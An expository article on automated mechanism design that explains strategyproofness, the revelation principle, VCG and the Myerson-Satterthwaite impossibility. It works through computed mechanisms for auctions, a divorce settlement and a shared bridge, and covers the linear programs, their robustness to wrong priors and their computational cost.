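# Automated mechanism design: computing, agreeing and verifying rules for a single interaction

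## What is a mechanism, and why build one for a single occasion?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory concerned with choosing rules for participants who want different things and who each know something the others do not. A mechanism is a set of such rules. It turns participants' messages into an outcome and, where money is used, into payments. Auctions, voting procedures and arbitration schemes are all mechanisms. The designer is the person or program that constructs the rules. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls the field rather unusual within economics for its engineering perspective. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces it to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973.

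For decades, designers would derive a rule by hand and prove that it behaved well across a broad class of situations, and other people would reuse it. In 2002, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer construct the mechanism for a single situation instead, and called this automated mechanism design. A small auction illustrates most of the definitions needed to judge their proposal.

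### The second-price auction

Three people submit sealed bids for a painting. It is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo, and each knows only their own figure. Under the first-price rule, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Ana has no reason to bid 10, because winning at 10 leaves her no better off than losing. She would like to bid just above 7, but she does not know Ben's figure, so she has to guess.

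Guesses of this kind can lead to an item going to someone who values it less. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, Conitzer's (2006) doctoral thesis, gives an example in which Sally sells an apple and an orange. Adding the orange to the apple is worth an extra $10 to Al, and the orange is worth $9 to Bill. Al thinks Bill is very unlikely to bid more than $1, so he bids $2 for the apple and only $3 for the pair. Bill bids $2 for the orange and wins it, even though Al values it more. Sally collects $4 in all, although there was enough competition for the orange alone to bring in $9.

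*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed an auction in which the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

None of them can do better with another bid. Ana's bid affects only whether she buys the painting, not the price, which is Ben's bid of 7. If she bids anything above 7, she wins and pays 7. If she bids below 7, she forgoes a gain of 3. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. More generally, whatever the highest rival bid is, a bidder wants to win exactly when its own value is above that bid, and a truthful bid wins in exactly those cases. As Conitzer puts it, a truthful bidder does as well as someone who already knew all the other bids.

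### The definitions

Every design problem has the same parts. There is a set of possible outcomes, which in the auction are the ways of assigning the painting. Each participant *i* has a type θᵢ, which is its private information, usually how much it values each outcome. Ana's type is 10. A participant of type θᵢ values outcome *o* at vᵢ(o, θᵢ). The prior is the probability distribution over types that the designer works from. Participant *i* makes a payment pᵢ, which is negative if the participant receives money. Economists usually assume that a participant's payoff is its value minus its payment, vᵢ(o, θᵢ) − pᵢ, and call such preferences quasilinear. This assumption leaves out participants who dislike risk or care what the others pay.

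The designer also has an objective, which is a quantity it wants to maximise in expectation, such as the participants' total value or the seller's revenue. The outcomes, participants, types, prior and objective together make up a setting.

In a direct mechanism the only thing a participant does is report a type, which may be false. The mechanism then consists of a function *f* from reports to outcomes and a payment function pᵢ for each participant. Write θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except *i*. If *i* has true type θᵢ and reports *r*, its payoff is

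Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) = vᵢ(f(r, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ).

The conditions designers most often impose can all be written in terms of this payoff. In the table, E is the average over the others' types under the prior, given *i*'s own type, and staying out is worth 0.

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) for all r, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ | The truth is a best report whatever the others report |
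| Bayesian incentive compatible | E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)] for all r, θᵢ | The truth is a best report on average, provided that the others are truthful |
| Individually rational, ex interim | E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)] ≥ 0 for all θᵢ | A participant that knows its own type, but not yet the others', does not expect to lose by joining |
| Individually rational, ex post | Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ 0 for all θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ | Even after all types are known, no truthful participant is worse off for having joined |

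The second-price auction satisfies the stricter version of both requirements. It is strategyproof, and it is individually rational ex post because losers pay nothing and the winner never pays more than its own bid. The two versions that average over the prior are easier to meet, but they hold only to the extent that the prior is accurate.

### Why designers look only at truthful mechanisms

As long as participants play optimally, a search restricted to direct mechanisms with truthful reports still covers every outcome that negotiation through offers, bluffs and counter-offers could produce. By the revelation principle, for any mechanism and any equilibrium of it (a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone), there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes.

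To prove this, suppose that participant *i* plays the move sᵢ(θᵢ) in the original mechanism's equilibrium when its type is θᵢ. A new mechanism can collect reported types, compute the move sᵢ for each one, and apply the old rules to those moves. If a participant of type θᵢ could gain in the new mechanism by reporting *r*, it could have gained in the old one by playing sᵢ(r) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ), which contradicts the assumption that sᵢ was an equilibrium strategy. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains the contradiction by saying that anyone with a reason to lie to the new mechanism would have had a reason to lie to themselves in the old game.

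A bargaining game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied illustrates the principle. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each one's value for the object is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for ⅔v + ¼ and a buyer with value *w* offers ⅔w + 1/12, so both usually name a price that differs from their true value. In the truthful version, both tell a broker their values in confidence, and the broker applies the two formulas for them. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.9, the broker computes an asking price of 0.45 and an offer of about 0.68, and they trade at about 0.57, the same price as in the original game.

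Novikov points out that the principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium but does not rule out other, untruthful ones in the same mechanism. The principle also assumes that participants can find their best strategy. Conitzer constructs settings in which a particular untruthful mechanism produces the same outcome as the best truthful one if a participant solves a hard computational problem, and a strictly better outcome if the participant fails.

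### Prices that a participant cannot move

A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each participant faces a menu of outcomes and prices that does not depend on its own report, and receives the option on that menu that is best for it according to its reported type. The second-price auction works because it meets this condition. Ana's menu is "nothing for 0, the painting for 7", and she prefers the painting. Ben and Cleo both face "nothing for 0, the painting for 10", and they prefer to buy nothing.

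If the menu is fixed and the participant gets the best item for the type it reports, a false report cannot get it a better item, so the mechanism is strategyproof. For the other direction, we start with a strategyproof mechanism, hold the others' reports fixed, and list every combination of outcome and payment that participant *i* could reach by varying its own report. That list does not depend on what *i* actually reports. No outcome can appear on it at two prices, since a participant facing the higher price would switch to the report that gives the lower one. The truthful report must also lead to the best item on the list, or the mechanism would not be strategyproof.

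Novikov credits Vladimir Burkov and A. K. Enaleev with proving a version of this in 1985, as part of Soviet research on the control of organisations. Western economists know the result as the taxation principle. It is useful to anyone facing unfamiliar rules, because a participant who can see that its own menu is fixed needs no further argument for reporting truthfully.

### The VCG mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to almost any collective choice in which money can change hands. It picks the outcome o* with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant the loss that its presence causes the others. If o₋ᵢ is the outcome that would be best for everyone except *i*, participant *i* pays

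pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(o₋ᵢ, θⱼ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(o*, θⱼ).

We can apply this to Sally's fruit. Suppose the apple alone is worth $2 to Al, so the pair is worth $12 to him. Giving Al both fruits creates $12 of value, while giving him the apple and Bill the orange creates $2 + $9 = $11, so Al gets both. Without Al, Bill would have had the orange, which is worth $9 to him, so Al pays $9. Bill pays nothing, and Sally earns more than twice what the first-price sale brought her.

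The prices on the menu ensure that *i* can do no better than tell the truth. The price to *i* of any outcome is a sum that *i* cannot influence, minus the value the others get from that outcome. The outcome with the largest payoff for *i* is therefore the one with the largest total value, counting *i*'s true value, and the VCG mechanism picks that outcome if *i* tells the truth.

The mechanism is general, but it maximises only total value, so it does not help a designer who cares about revenue or fairness. Its payments also usually do not sum to zero. Conitzer cites a result of Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no strategyproof mechanism can always choose the best outcome and always keep the money within the group.

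### An impossibility, and what it leaves open

Relaxing strategyproofness to Bayesian incentive compatibility removes that obstacle, but there is another. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered one seller with a single object and one buyer. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so there is no outside money. The seller's and buyer's values are independent. The seller's value has positive probability density over the whole of an interval [a₁, b₁], the buyer's over the whole of an interval [a₂, b₂], and the interiors of the intervals overlap. They proved that under these conditions no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational ex interim and efficient all at once, where efficient means that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more and never when the seller does.

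They also calculated that if both values are uniform between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 for efficient trade to be possible. Without that subsidy, the best available mechanism makes the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. Chatterjee and Samuelson's midpoint game already does this, so no other form of bargaining could improve on it.

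When the prior meets the density condition, the theorem rules out a mechanism with all these properties, however carefully a designer tailors the rules. No single mechanism can therefore have them all for every two-person trade, but one may exist for a particular trade whose prior does not meet the condition. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability ½. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and the rule "sell at price 2 if both are willing" produces a trade in exactly that case.

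They add that the impossibility returns with any positive density over the intervals, however small. If the density is small, though, little of the gain from trade is lost. A fixed price of 2 is still strategyproof whatever the values are, because neither side can change it. It is no longer perfectly efficient, because it will occasionally miss a good trade, such as one between a seller at 2.2 and a buyer at 2.8.

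Othman and Sandholm (2009), in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, used automated mechanism design to study how common such exceptions are in settings with finitely many possible values. The impossibility seemed to hold generally once the number of values was large, but in settings with a realistic structure of values, it failed surprisingly often.

A worked case comes from the thesis chapter *Automated Mechanism Design*, on public goods, where a similar impossibility theorem applies. Two participants, here called West and East, must decide whether to pay for a bridge that costs 6. It is worth 10 to West with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. It is worth 11 to East with probability 0.4 and otherwise 2. The solver looked for the most efficient Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism and returned these rules:

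| West's report | East's report | Bridge | West pays | East pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | yes | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | yes | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | yes | 0.67 | 5.33 |

The bridge is built exactly when it is worth more than it costs, and the payments add up to its cost. When the designers required strategyproofness instead, the best mechanism the solver could find left the bridge unbuilt a third of the time if only East valued it highly.

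The success depends quite precisely on this prior. If East's value is 11, a truthful report brings East an expected payoff of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5.67 = 5.4. If East claims a value of 2 instead, the bridge is built only if West values it at 10, but East then pays just 2, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. East is therefore indifferent between the two reports. If the true probability that West values the bridge at 10 were 0.7 and East knew it, the lie would bring 6.3 and the truth about 5.5. An error in the prior can thus remove the reason to be honest, which is a different kind of damage than it does under the fixed price of 2.

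### The case for tailor-made rules

Conitzer and Sandholm gave several reasons for designing a mechanism for each setting, one of which is that doing so can sometimes avoid an impossibility theorem. Where the impossibility still holds, the computed mechanism at least keeps the loss as small as the setting allows.

Another reason is that real objectives are often complicated. In Conitzer's example, Sally wants as much revenue as possible up to $6, and then the greatest combined payoff for Al and Bill, provided that Al's payoff does not exceed Bill's by more than 3. Nobody has derived a mechanism for those goals, and probably nobody will. Even maximizing revenue alone is hard. Roger Myerson solved that problem for a single item in 1981, but Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in the survey *Automated Mechanism Design* that almost nothing is known analytically about the best strategyproof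 auction for several bidders and several items. Sally can do without a general theory, though, because she only needs rules for two fruits and two buyers.

Money may also be unavailable. Many standard mechanisms rely on payments to keep reports honest, but *Automated Mechanism Design* mentions barter marketplaces that do not allow payments and software agents that cannot make them. In such settings, a program can search for the best mechanism that does not use payments.

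A mechanism built for one occasion can also use information that general mechanisms do not. The VCG mechanism is robust because it works without a prior, but a seller who knows something about the bidders can earn more. In one of the chapter's examples, two bidders compete for two items, and each bidder has one of four equally likely types. The computed auction brings in 3.9375 on average and the VCG mechanism 2.6875, so using the prior raises the seller's expected revenue by nearly 50%. This is only one small example, and according to the chapter, VCG comes close to the best possible revenue as the number of bidders grows.

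The last reason is labour. Deriving a mechanism by hand takes an expert, and Sally wants to get back to growing fruit.

These arguments are about what the method could do, and practical use has lagged behind. Curry and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used very general automated techniques to put an important mechanism into use. They were encouraged by a narrower case, in which tuning a single parameter of Yahoo's advertising auctions had raised revenue by millions of dollars.

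Automated mechanism design differs from algorithmic mechanism design, a field that Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen founded. Running the VCG mechanism can take a lot of computation, because the operator has to find the best outcome once with everybody present and again with each participant left out in turn. In an auction where people bid on bundles of items, each of those problems is NP-complete, so large cases may take too long to solve exactly. Approximate answers can destroy the incentive to be truthful. Researchers in algorithmic mechanism design therefore devise, by hand, mechanisms that a computer can run quickly. In automated mechanism design, a computer devises the mechanism, often by linear programming, and the resulting rules may be quick or slow to run.

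### From a design tool to rules made along the way

Conitzer described the computer as producing a custom mechanism "on the fly". Sally can easily use one because she owns the fruit. She can announce whatever rules her program finds, and Al and Bill can bid or walk away. Agents already in the middle of a negotiation or a joint task may have nobody with that authority. One of them must then propose the computed mechanism, and the others must accept it. The proposer will often have a stake in the result, and the others have good reason to accept it only if they can trust that the rules work as described.

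A standard auction is easier to trust than a newly computed mechanism because a bidder who doubts that honesty is safe can look up the proof in the literature. For a sale of two items to three bidders, the solver in *Automated Mechanism Design* took 5.9 seconds to find the best auction. The rule for who gets what was a table with 512 entries, too large to print in the chapter, and a bidder would have to decide whether to report truthfully under that rule without any literature on it to consult.

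## How does a computer find the best mechanism for one case?

A computed mechanism is a table that lists, for each combination of types the participants might report, the probability of every outcome and what each participant pays. The three-bidder auction needed 512 entries because each bidder had eight possible types, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm saw that a designer who knows the setting can write every requirement on the table as a linear inequality. Standard optimisation software can then find the best table.

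### The linear program

Let a profile θ be a list of types, one for each participant, and let γ(θ) be its probability under the prior. The unknowns are x(θ, o), the probability that the mechanism picks outcome *o* after the reports θ, and pᵢ(θ), the amount participant *i* then pays. The payoff formula from before now averages over the possible outcomes:

Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) = Σₒ x((r, θ₋ᵢ), o) vᵢ(o, θᵢ) − pᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ).

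A designer who wants a strategyproof mechanism that is individually rational ex post chooses x and p to maximise

Σ_θ γ(θ) [ Σₒ x(θ, o) g(θ, o) + c Σᵢ pᵢ(θ) ]

subject to these conditions, for every participant *i*, profile θ and report *r*:

- Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ), so that no lie pays;
- Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ 0, so that nobody loses by joining;
- Σₒ x(θ, o) = 1 and x(θ, o) ≥ 0, so that the x's are probabilities.

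Here g(θ, o) is the value of outcome *o* to the designer when the types are θ. The number c is 1 for a seller who keeps the payments, 0 for a designer who ignores them, and −1 for one who counts them as a loss to the participants.

The designer does not know anyone's true type, but it knows which types are possible, so it can write one inequality for each pair of a true type and a false report. The program is linear because the values and the prior are fixed numbers, and each unknown is multiplied only by fixed numbers. For Bayesian incentive compatibility, the designer averages both sides of the first condition over the others' types, which keeps it linear.

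Conitzer and Sandholm gave this program for settings without payments in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, and the thesis chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* added payments. With *n* participants, at most *T* types each and a set *O* of outcomes, the program solves for at most Tⁿ|O| probabilities. The right-hand column gives the sizes for the three-bidder auction, which has 16 possible outcomes.

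| Part of the program | Number, at most | Three-bidder auction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome probabilities | Tⁿ × number of outcomes | 8,192 |
| Payments | nTⁿ | 1,536 |
| Individual rationality, ex post | nTⁿ | 1,536 |
| Individual rationality, ex interim | nT | 24 |
| Strategyproofness | nTⁿ⁺¹ | 12,288 |
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | nT² | 192 |

Strategyproofness needs a separate inequality for every profile. The Bayesian condition averages over the others' types, so it needs only one for each combination of participant, true type and alternative report.

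### A divorce settlement

The chapter illustrates the program with a husband and wife who jointly own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either of them, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse has a low attachment to the painting with probability 0.8 and a high attachment with probability 0.2. Their values are the same:

| Attachment | Gets the painting | The other gets it | Joint ownership | Painting burns |
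|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| High | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

The arbitrator is benevolent and wants the highest total value. If the arbitrator could see the types, the average total would be 0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × 100 = 37.28.

Suppose the arbitrator cannot use payments or lotteries and requires strategyproofness. The solver found a rule that gives the painting to the husband whatever anyone reports, for an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6. Always giving it to the wife does equally well. No rule whose outcome depends on the reports can be strategyproof here, because each spouse ranks the four outcomes in the same order whether their type is low or high. If the husband's two reports led to different outcomes, both types of husband would prefer the same one, and one of them would have to lie to get it.

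The two types differ only in how strongly they care. Bayesian incentive compatibility lets the arbitrator use that difference, because a spouse who does not know the other's report has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. The solver then returned these rules:

| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Wife reports low | joint ownership | husband gets it |
| Wife reports high | wife gets it | painting burns |

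The expected total rises to 0.64 × 2 + 0.32 × 100 − 0.04 × 20 = 32.48. We can check the husband's incentives one line at a time:

| Husband's attachment | His report | If the wife is low (0.8) | If the wife is high (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Low | high | 2 | −10 | −0.4 |
| High | high | 100 | −10 | 78 |
| High | low | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Honesty is better for both types, and the wife's figures are identical. In the second line, this is because the arbitrator burns the painting after two high reports. If the arbitrator gave it to the wife instead, a low husband who claimed to be high would expect 1.6, twice what he would expect from being honest.

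These rules work only if each spouse reports without knowing the other's report and the arbitrator follows the rules. A low husband who knew that his wife had reported low would claim to be high and get the whole painting. If both spouses report high, the arbitrator would then prefer almost any other outcome to burning the painting. The threat of burning it deters lying only if the arbitrator can follow the rules even when it would later prefer not to, an ability economists call commitment.

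Lotteries improve the result again. If only one spouse reports high, the best randomised mechanism gives that spouse the painting. If both report low, the husband gets it with probability 0.57 and the wife with probability 0.43. If both report high, the arbitrator burns it with probability 0.45 and otherwise gives it to the husband. The expected total is about 35.1.

With these figures, a low husband who tells the truth expects 0.8 × 0.57 × 2 = 0.912. If he claims to be high, he expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 10) = 0.92. The published table therefore gives him a tiny reason to lie, but only because its probabilities are rounded to two decimals. With probabilities of 25/44 and 5/11, which round to 0.57 and 0.45, a low husband and a low wife are each exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A high husband expects about 90 if he tells the truth and about 46 if he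 lies.

Allowing payments brings the result closer still to the ideal. When the arbitrator could charge the spouses but counted every payment as a loss to them, the best deterministic strategyproof mechanism offered the painting to the wife for 2 and otherwise gave it to the husband. A wife who values the painting highly buys it, and one who values it little has no reason to. The painting is never burned, and the expected total after subtracting her payment is 36.88. An arbitrator who wanted to maximise the fees would choose quite different rules.

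### The price of strategyproofness on the bridge

The bridge that costs 6 shows what a designer gives up by insisting on strategyproofness when the mechanism can use payments. The bridge is worth 10 or 1 to West and 11 or 2 to East, and the solver's Bayesian mechanism made the right decision every time without wasting money. General mechanisms cannot match this. As Sandholm explains in a 2003 overview also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, the VCG mechanism collects payments that the designer then has to burn. The dAGVA mechanism, a Bayesian relative of VCG, burns no money, but it does not guarantee that everyone will want to participate.

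When the designers required strategyproofness and ex post individual rationality, the solver returned these rules:

| West's report | East's report | Probability of building | West pays on average | East pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The 0.67 follows from the other entries. When West reports 10 and East reports 2, East can pay at most 2. East must therefore pay at most 2 when both report high values, or else it would claim the low one. West then pays at least 4 of the 6 and gains at most 6. Let *q* be the probability of building when only East reports a high value. West can pay at most *q* on average in that case, since the bridge is worth only 1 to it. If West's value is really 10, it would gain at least 10q − q = 9q by claiming 1. It gains at most 6 by reporting honestly, so *q*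 cannot exceed 2/3.

The Bayesian mechanism avoids this chain because East pays 5.33 when both report high values. If East knew West's report, it would claim the low value and pay 2, but without knowing the report, it risks losing the bridge by making that claim.

Requiring strategyproofness reduces the expected gain only slightly in this case. After subtracting the cost of the bridge, the gain is 6.72 under the Bayesian mechanism and 6.40 under the strategyproof one. If the participants also refused lotteries, *q* would have to be 0 and the gain would fall to 5.76.

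### The first computed auctions

The chapter tested the method on a single-item auction, a problem Myerson had already solved. There were two bidders, whose values were equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The solver returned what is in effect Myerson's auction, in which the seller keeps the item if both bids are below 0.5 and otherwise sells it to the highest bidder. The solver found this rule for one prior and did not derive the general theorem.

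The sale of two items to two bidders, which brought in 3.9375, had no known solution. Each bidder had a high value of 2 or a low value of 1 for each item, and a bidder with two high values got a bonus of 2 for winning both. The computed rules never give an item to the wrong bidder, but they sometimes withhold one. If one bidder reports two low values and the other reports a high value for only one item, the seller sells that item and keeps the other, because selling the other cheaply would let bidders with high values pretend their values were low.

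If every item went to the bidders who valued it most, the total value would average 4.375, and the seller collects 90% of that. Adding up the VCG mechanism's payments over the sixteen profiles gives 2.625 rather than the chapter's 2.6875, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

In the three-bidder auction, the types also specified whether the two items were worth more or less together than apart, and the solver used this to decide who wins them. Suppose one bidder reports high values for both items and each of the other two reports a high value for a different item. The first bidder wins both if they are worth more to it together. Otherwise, the other two win one each.

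Researchers also use the linear program to look for a general closed formula that people can interpret, since solving it for one case gives only a table. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions put an upper limit on the first one's objective. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) treats the dual of the revenue problem as a flow between types. A flow that meets the dual's conditions suggests a mechanism. If that mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational, its revenue equals the limit, so it must be optimal.

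### When the prior is wrong

All of these programs take the prior as given. Many economists object on principle. The Wilson doctrine, named after the economist Robert Wilson, holds that a mechanism should not depend on a prior, because the designer often does not know it. Sandholm's overview argues, however, that designers often know a good deal. For example, a large company has statistics on its established suppliers' costs and capacities, and it would be silly to ignore them. A seller who wants to maximize revenue also has to use a prior.

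An error in the prior affects strategyproof and Bayesian mechanisms differently. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues, 2023) measures this error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the prior and the true distribution give to any event. If the two distributions are close and the true one allows the same types, a strategyproof mechanism remains strategyproof and loses little performance. A Bayesian mechanism also loses little performance if participants stay truthful, but it becomes only approximately incentive compatible, so some participants may gain a little by lying.

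How much they gain depends on the stakes. A small error is enough to change the choice of a participant who is indifferent, as East was in the Bayesian bridge mechanism. Optimisation tends to produce such indifference, because a solver keeps improving the objective until going further would break some condition.

The most profitable Bayesian mechanisms are also among the most fragile. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1985 that a seller can often collect a buyer's entire value if the buyer's type is correlated with something the seller can observe later. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a later signal is high with probability 0.2 if the value is 1 and 0.8 if it is 2. A fixed price earns at most 1 on average. The seller can instead charge buyers whatever value they report, and require those who report 1 to take a bet that pays them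 0.5 if the signal is low and costs them 2 if it is high.

To a buyer who values the item at 1, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. A buyer who values it at 2 expects to lose 1.5 on the bet, more than the 1 saved by lying. Both therefore tell the truth, and the seller earns 1.5. But if the true probability of a high signal is 0.25 for a buyer who values the item at 1, that buyer expects to lose 0.125 and refuses to take part. Revenue then falls back to 1, no more than the fixed price earns.

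In *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo measured this fragility by letting buyers with different values hold the same beliefs about the signal, so the bets could no longer distinguish them. As this overlap grew, the best possible revenue fell quickly towards what a single fixed price would earn, which was 0.55 of the buyers' full value in their simulations. They suggest this helps explain why sellers rarely, if ever, use Crémer and McLean's mechanism.

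A designer who is unsure of the prior can build the uncertainty into the program. *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) starts with a set of distributions that the data did not rule out, and requires participation and truthfulness under every one of them. This gives infinitely many conditions, so the solver adds them only as needed. For each candidate mechanism, a small linear program finds the distribution under which a condition fails worst, and the solver adds that condition and solves again. If the set includes every possible belief about the signal, the result is the best mechanism whose guarantees hold whatever the signal turns out to be. A narrower set gives the designer more freedom.

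They tested this on one bidder with ten possible values and a signal with ten possible levels. The designer estimated the distribution from samples and computed a mechanism, and the simulated bidder then told the truth, lied or stayed out, whichever was best for it. Even with 10,000 samples, the ordinary Bayesian mechanism earned no more than the mechanism that did not rely on the bidder's beliefs. The robust mechanism matched that belief-free mechanism when samples were few and clearly beat it from about 10,000 samples, which is a lot of data for a rule meant to be used once. The researchers regard their result as a lower limit because they used a simple estimation method and assumed no prior knowledge. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) similarly warns that, when several items are sold, a mechanism that does well under an estimated prior may have overfitted the prior's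 details.

The designer can also be wrong about what each type wants. Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer, in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, computed rules for combining ratings, such as reviewers' scores for a conference paper. The rules were strategyproof if each reviewer's dissatisfaction grew with distance from their preferred score exactly as the designer had assumed. If it grew slightly differently, a reviewer might gain by lying. Taking the median score avoids this problem, because it is strategyproof however fast dissatisfaction grows with distance.

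Some of the computed rules also looked arbitrary. One produced a 4 when the first reviewer gave a 4 and the second gave a 5, but a 5 when those scores were swapped. A designer can prevent this by adding a symmetry condition, which also shrinks the program. Another rule had probabilities such as 0.9594, which a designer cannot easily remove. With three reviewers, such oddities were rarer, and for one pattern of dissatisfaction the computed rule was the median. When the objective combined total satisfaction with equity, plain averaging scored slightly better than the computed rules for three reviewers and five scores, even if one reviewer manipulated the average.

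### Why lotteries make the computation easier

Many participants would not accept an outcome that depends on a lottery. To rule lotteries out, the designer requires every x(θ, o) to be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into a mixed integer program. This makes the problem much harder. Deterministic design is NP-complete in most variants, even with a single participant who reports a type. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

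The chapter proves this by showing that a fast method for designing mechanisms would also solve MINSAT, which is known to be NP-complete. A MINSAT problem consists of a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that as few clauses as possible hold.

The proof turns the clauses into a design problem with one participant, who reports a type, and no payments. Each variable and each clause has its own type. A participant with the type for variable A values the outcomes "A true" and "A false" so highly that any good mechanism must choose one of them. The mechanism's choices for the variable types therefore set every variable to true or false.

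For a clause type, the designer prefers a special outcome that is worth 2 to somebody else and nothing to the participant. The alternative is worth 1 to the participant and nothing to anyone else. But a participant with the type for "A is true or B is false" also values the outcomes "A true" and "B false" at 1. If the mechanism produces "A true" for the type A, this participant would rather claim to be type A than accept the special outcome, so the designer has to settle for 1 instead of 2. This happens for exactly those clauses that hold, so the best mechanism makes the fewest clauses hold.

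With lotteries, the mechanism can assign type A the outcome "A true" half the time and "A false" half the time, which removes the need to solve the puzzle. Any random mixture of two truthful mechanisms is also truthful, so the possible mechanisms form a region without gaps. Linear programming finds the best point in that region in polynomial time for any fixed number of participants, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

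Allowing lotteries never hurts the designer, since every deterministic mechanism remains available, and it sometimes helps. Suppose a seller has items A and B and faces one buyer. The buyer wants only A with probability 0.3 and only B with probability 0.3, and values the wanted item at 1. With probability 0.4 the buyer is flexible and values either item, or both together, at 0.75. Without lotteries, the best mechanism earns 0.825 on average. It sells A for 0.75 and the pair for 1, so a buyer who wants only A pays 0.25 less than A is worth to them. With lotteries, the best mechanism sells each item for 1 and also sells a ticket for 0.75 that gives A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise. A flexible buyer takes the ticket. A buyer who wants only A gains nothing by switching to it, because a 75% chance of A is worth exactly 0.75. The seller therefore collects every buyer's full value, which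 averages 0.9.

Deterministic design is easy when payments are possible and the designer wants only to maximize total value, regardless of where the money goes, because the VCG mechanism does this. It is an open question whether a computer can find the best deterministic mechanism in polynomial time when the mechanism must be strategyproof, individually rational ex post and exactly balanced, meaning that payments sum to zero (Conitzer 2026, *Open problem*). NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, though. According to Sandholm's overview, commercial software could usually design a deterministic mechanism with tens of types and tens of outcomes in under a minute.

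### How quickly the program grows

The number of participants is a more serious limit, because the size of the program grows exponentially with it. Ten participants with four types each have 4¹⁰ profiles, more than a million, and the mechanism needs an entry for each. The chapter reports solution times, in seconds on computers of the early 2000s, for random problems with four outcomes, four types per participant and no payments.

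| Participants | Deterministic, strategyproof | Randomised, strategyproof | Deterministic, Bayesian | Randomised, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

Even the easiest kind, the randomised Bayesian mechanism, took 33 seconds with seven participants. With eight, the program exceeded its 400-megabyte memory limit. Extra outcomes added little time, and a problem with 100 of them took 1.56 seconds. Maximising revenue was harder than maximising total value, and in the deterministic strategyproof case the solver had found no optimal mechanism after six hours. Faster machines can solve larger problems, but each new participant still multiplies the number of profiles by the number of types.

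Random problems may overstate the difficulty because they have no structure. The 512-profile auction took less than half as long to solve as random problems with the same dimensions. Small problems can also involve large sums, as in the chapter's example of a sale of two Picassos.

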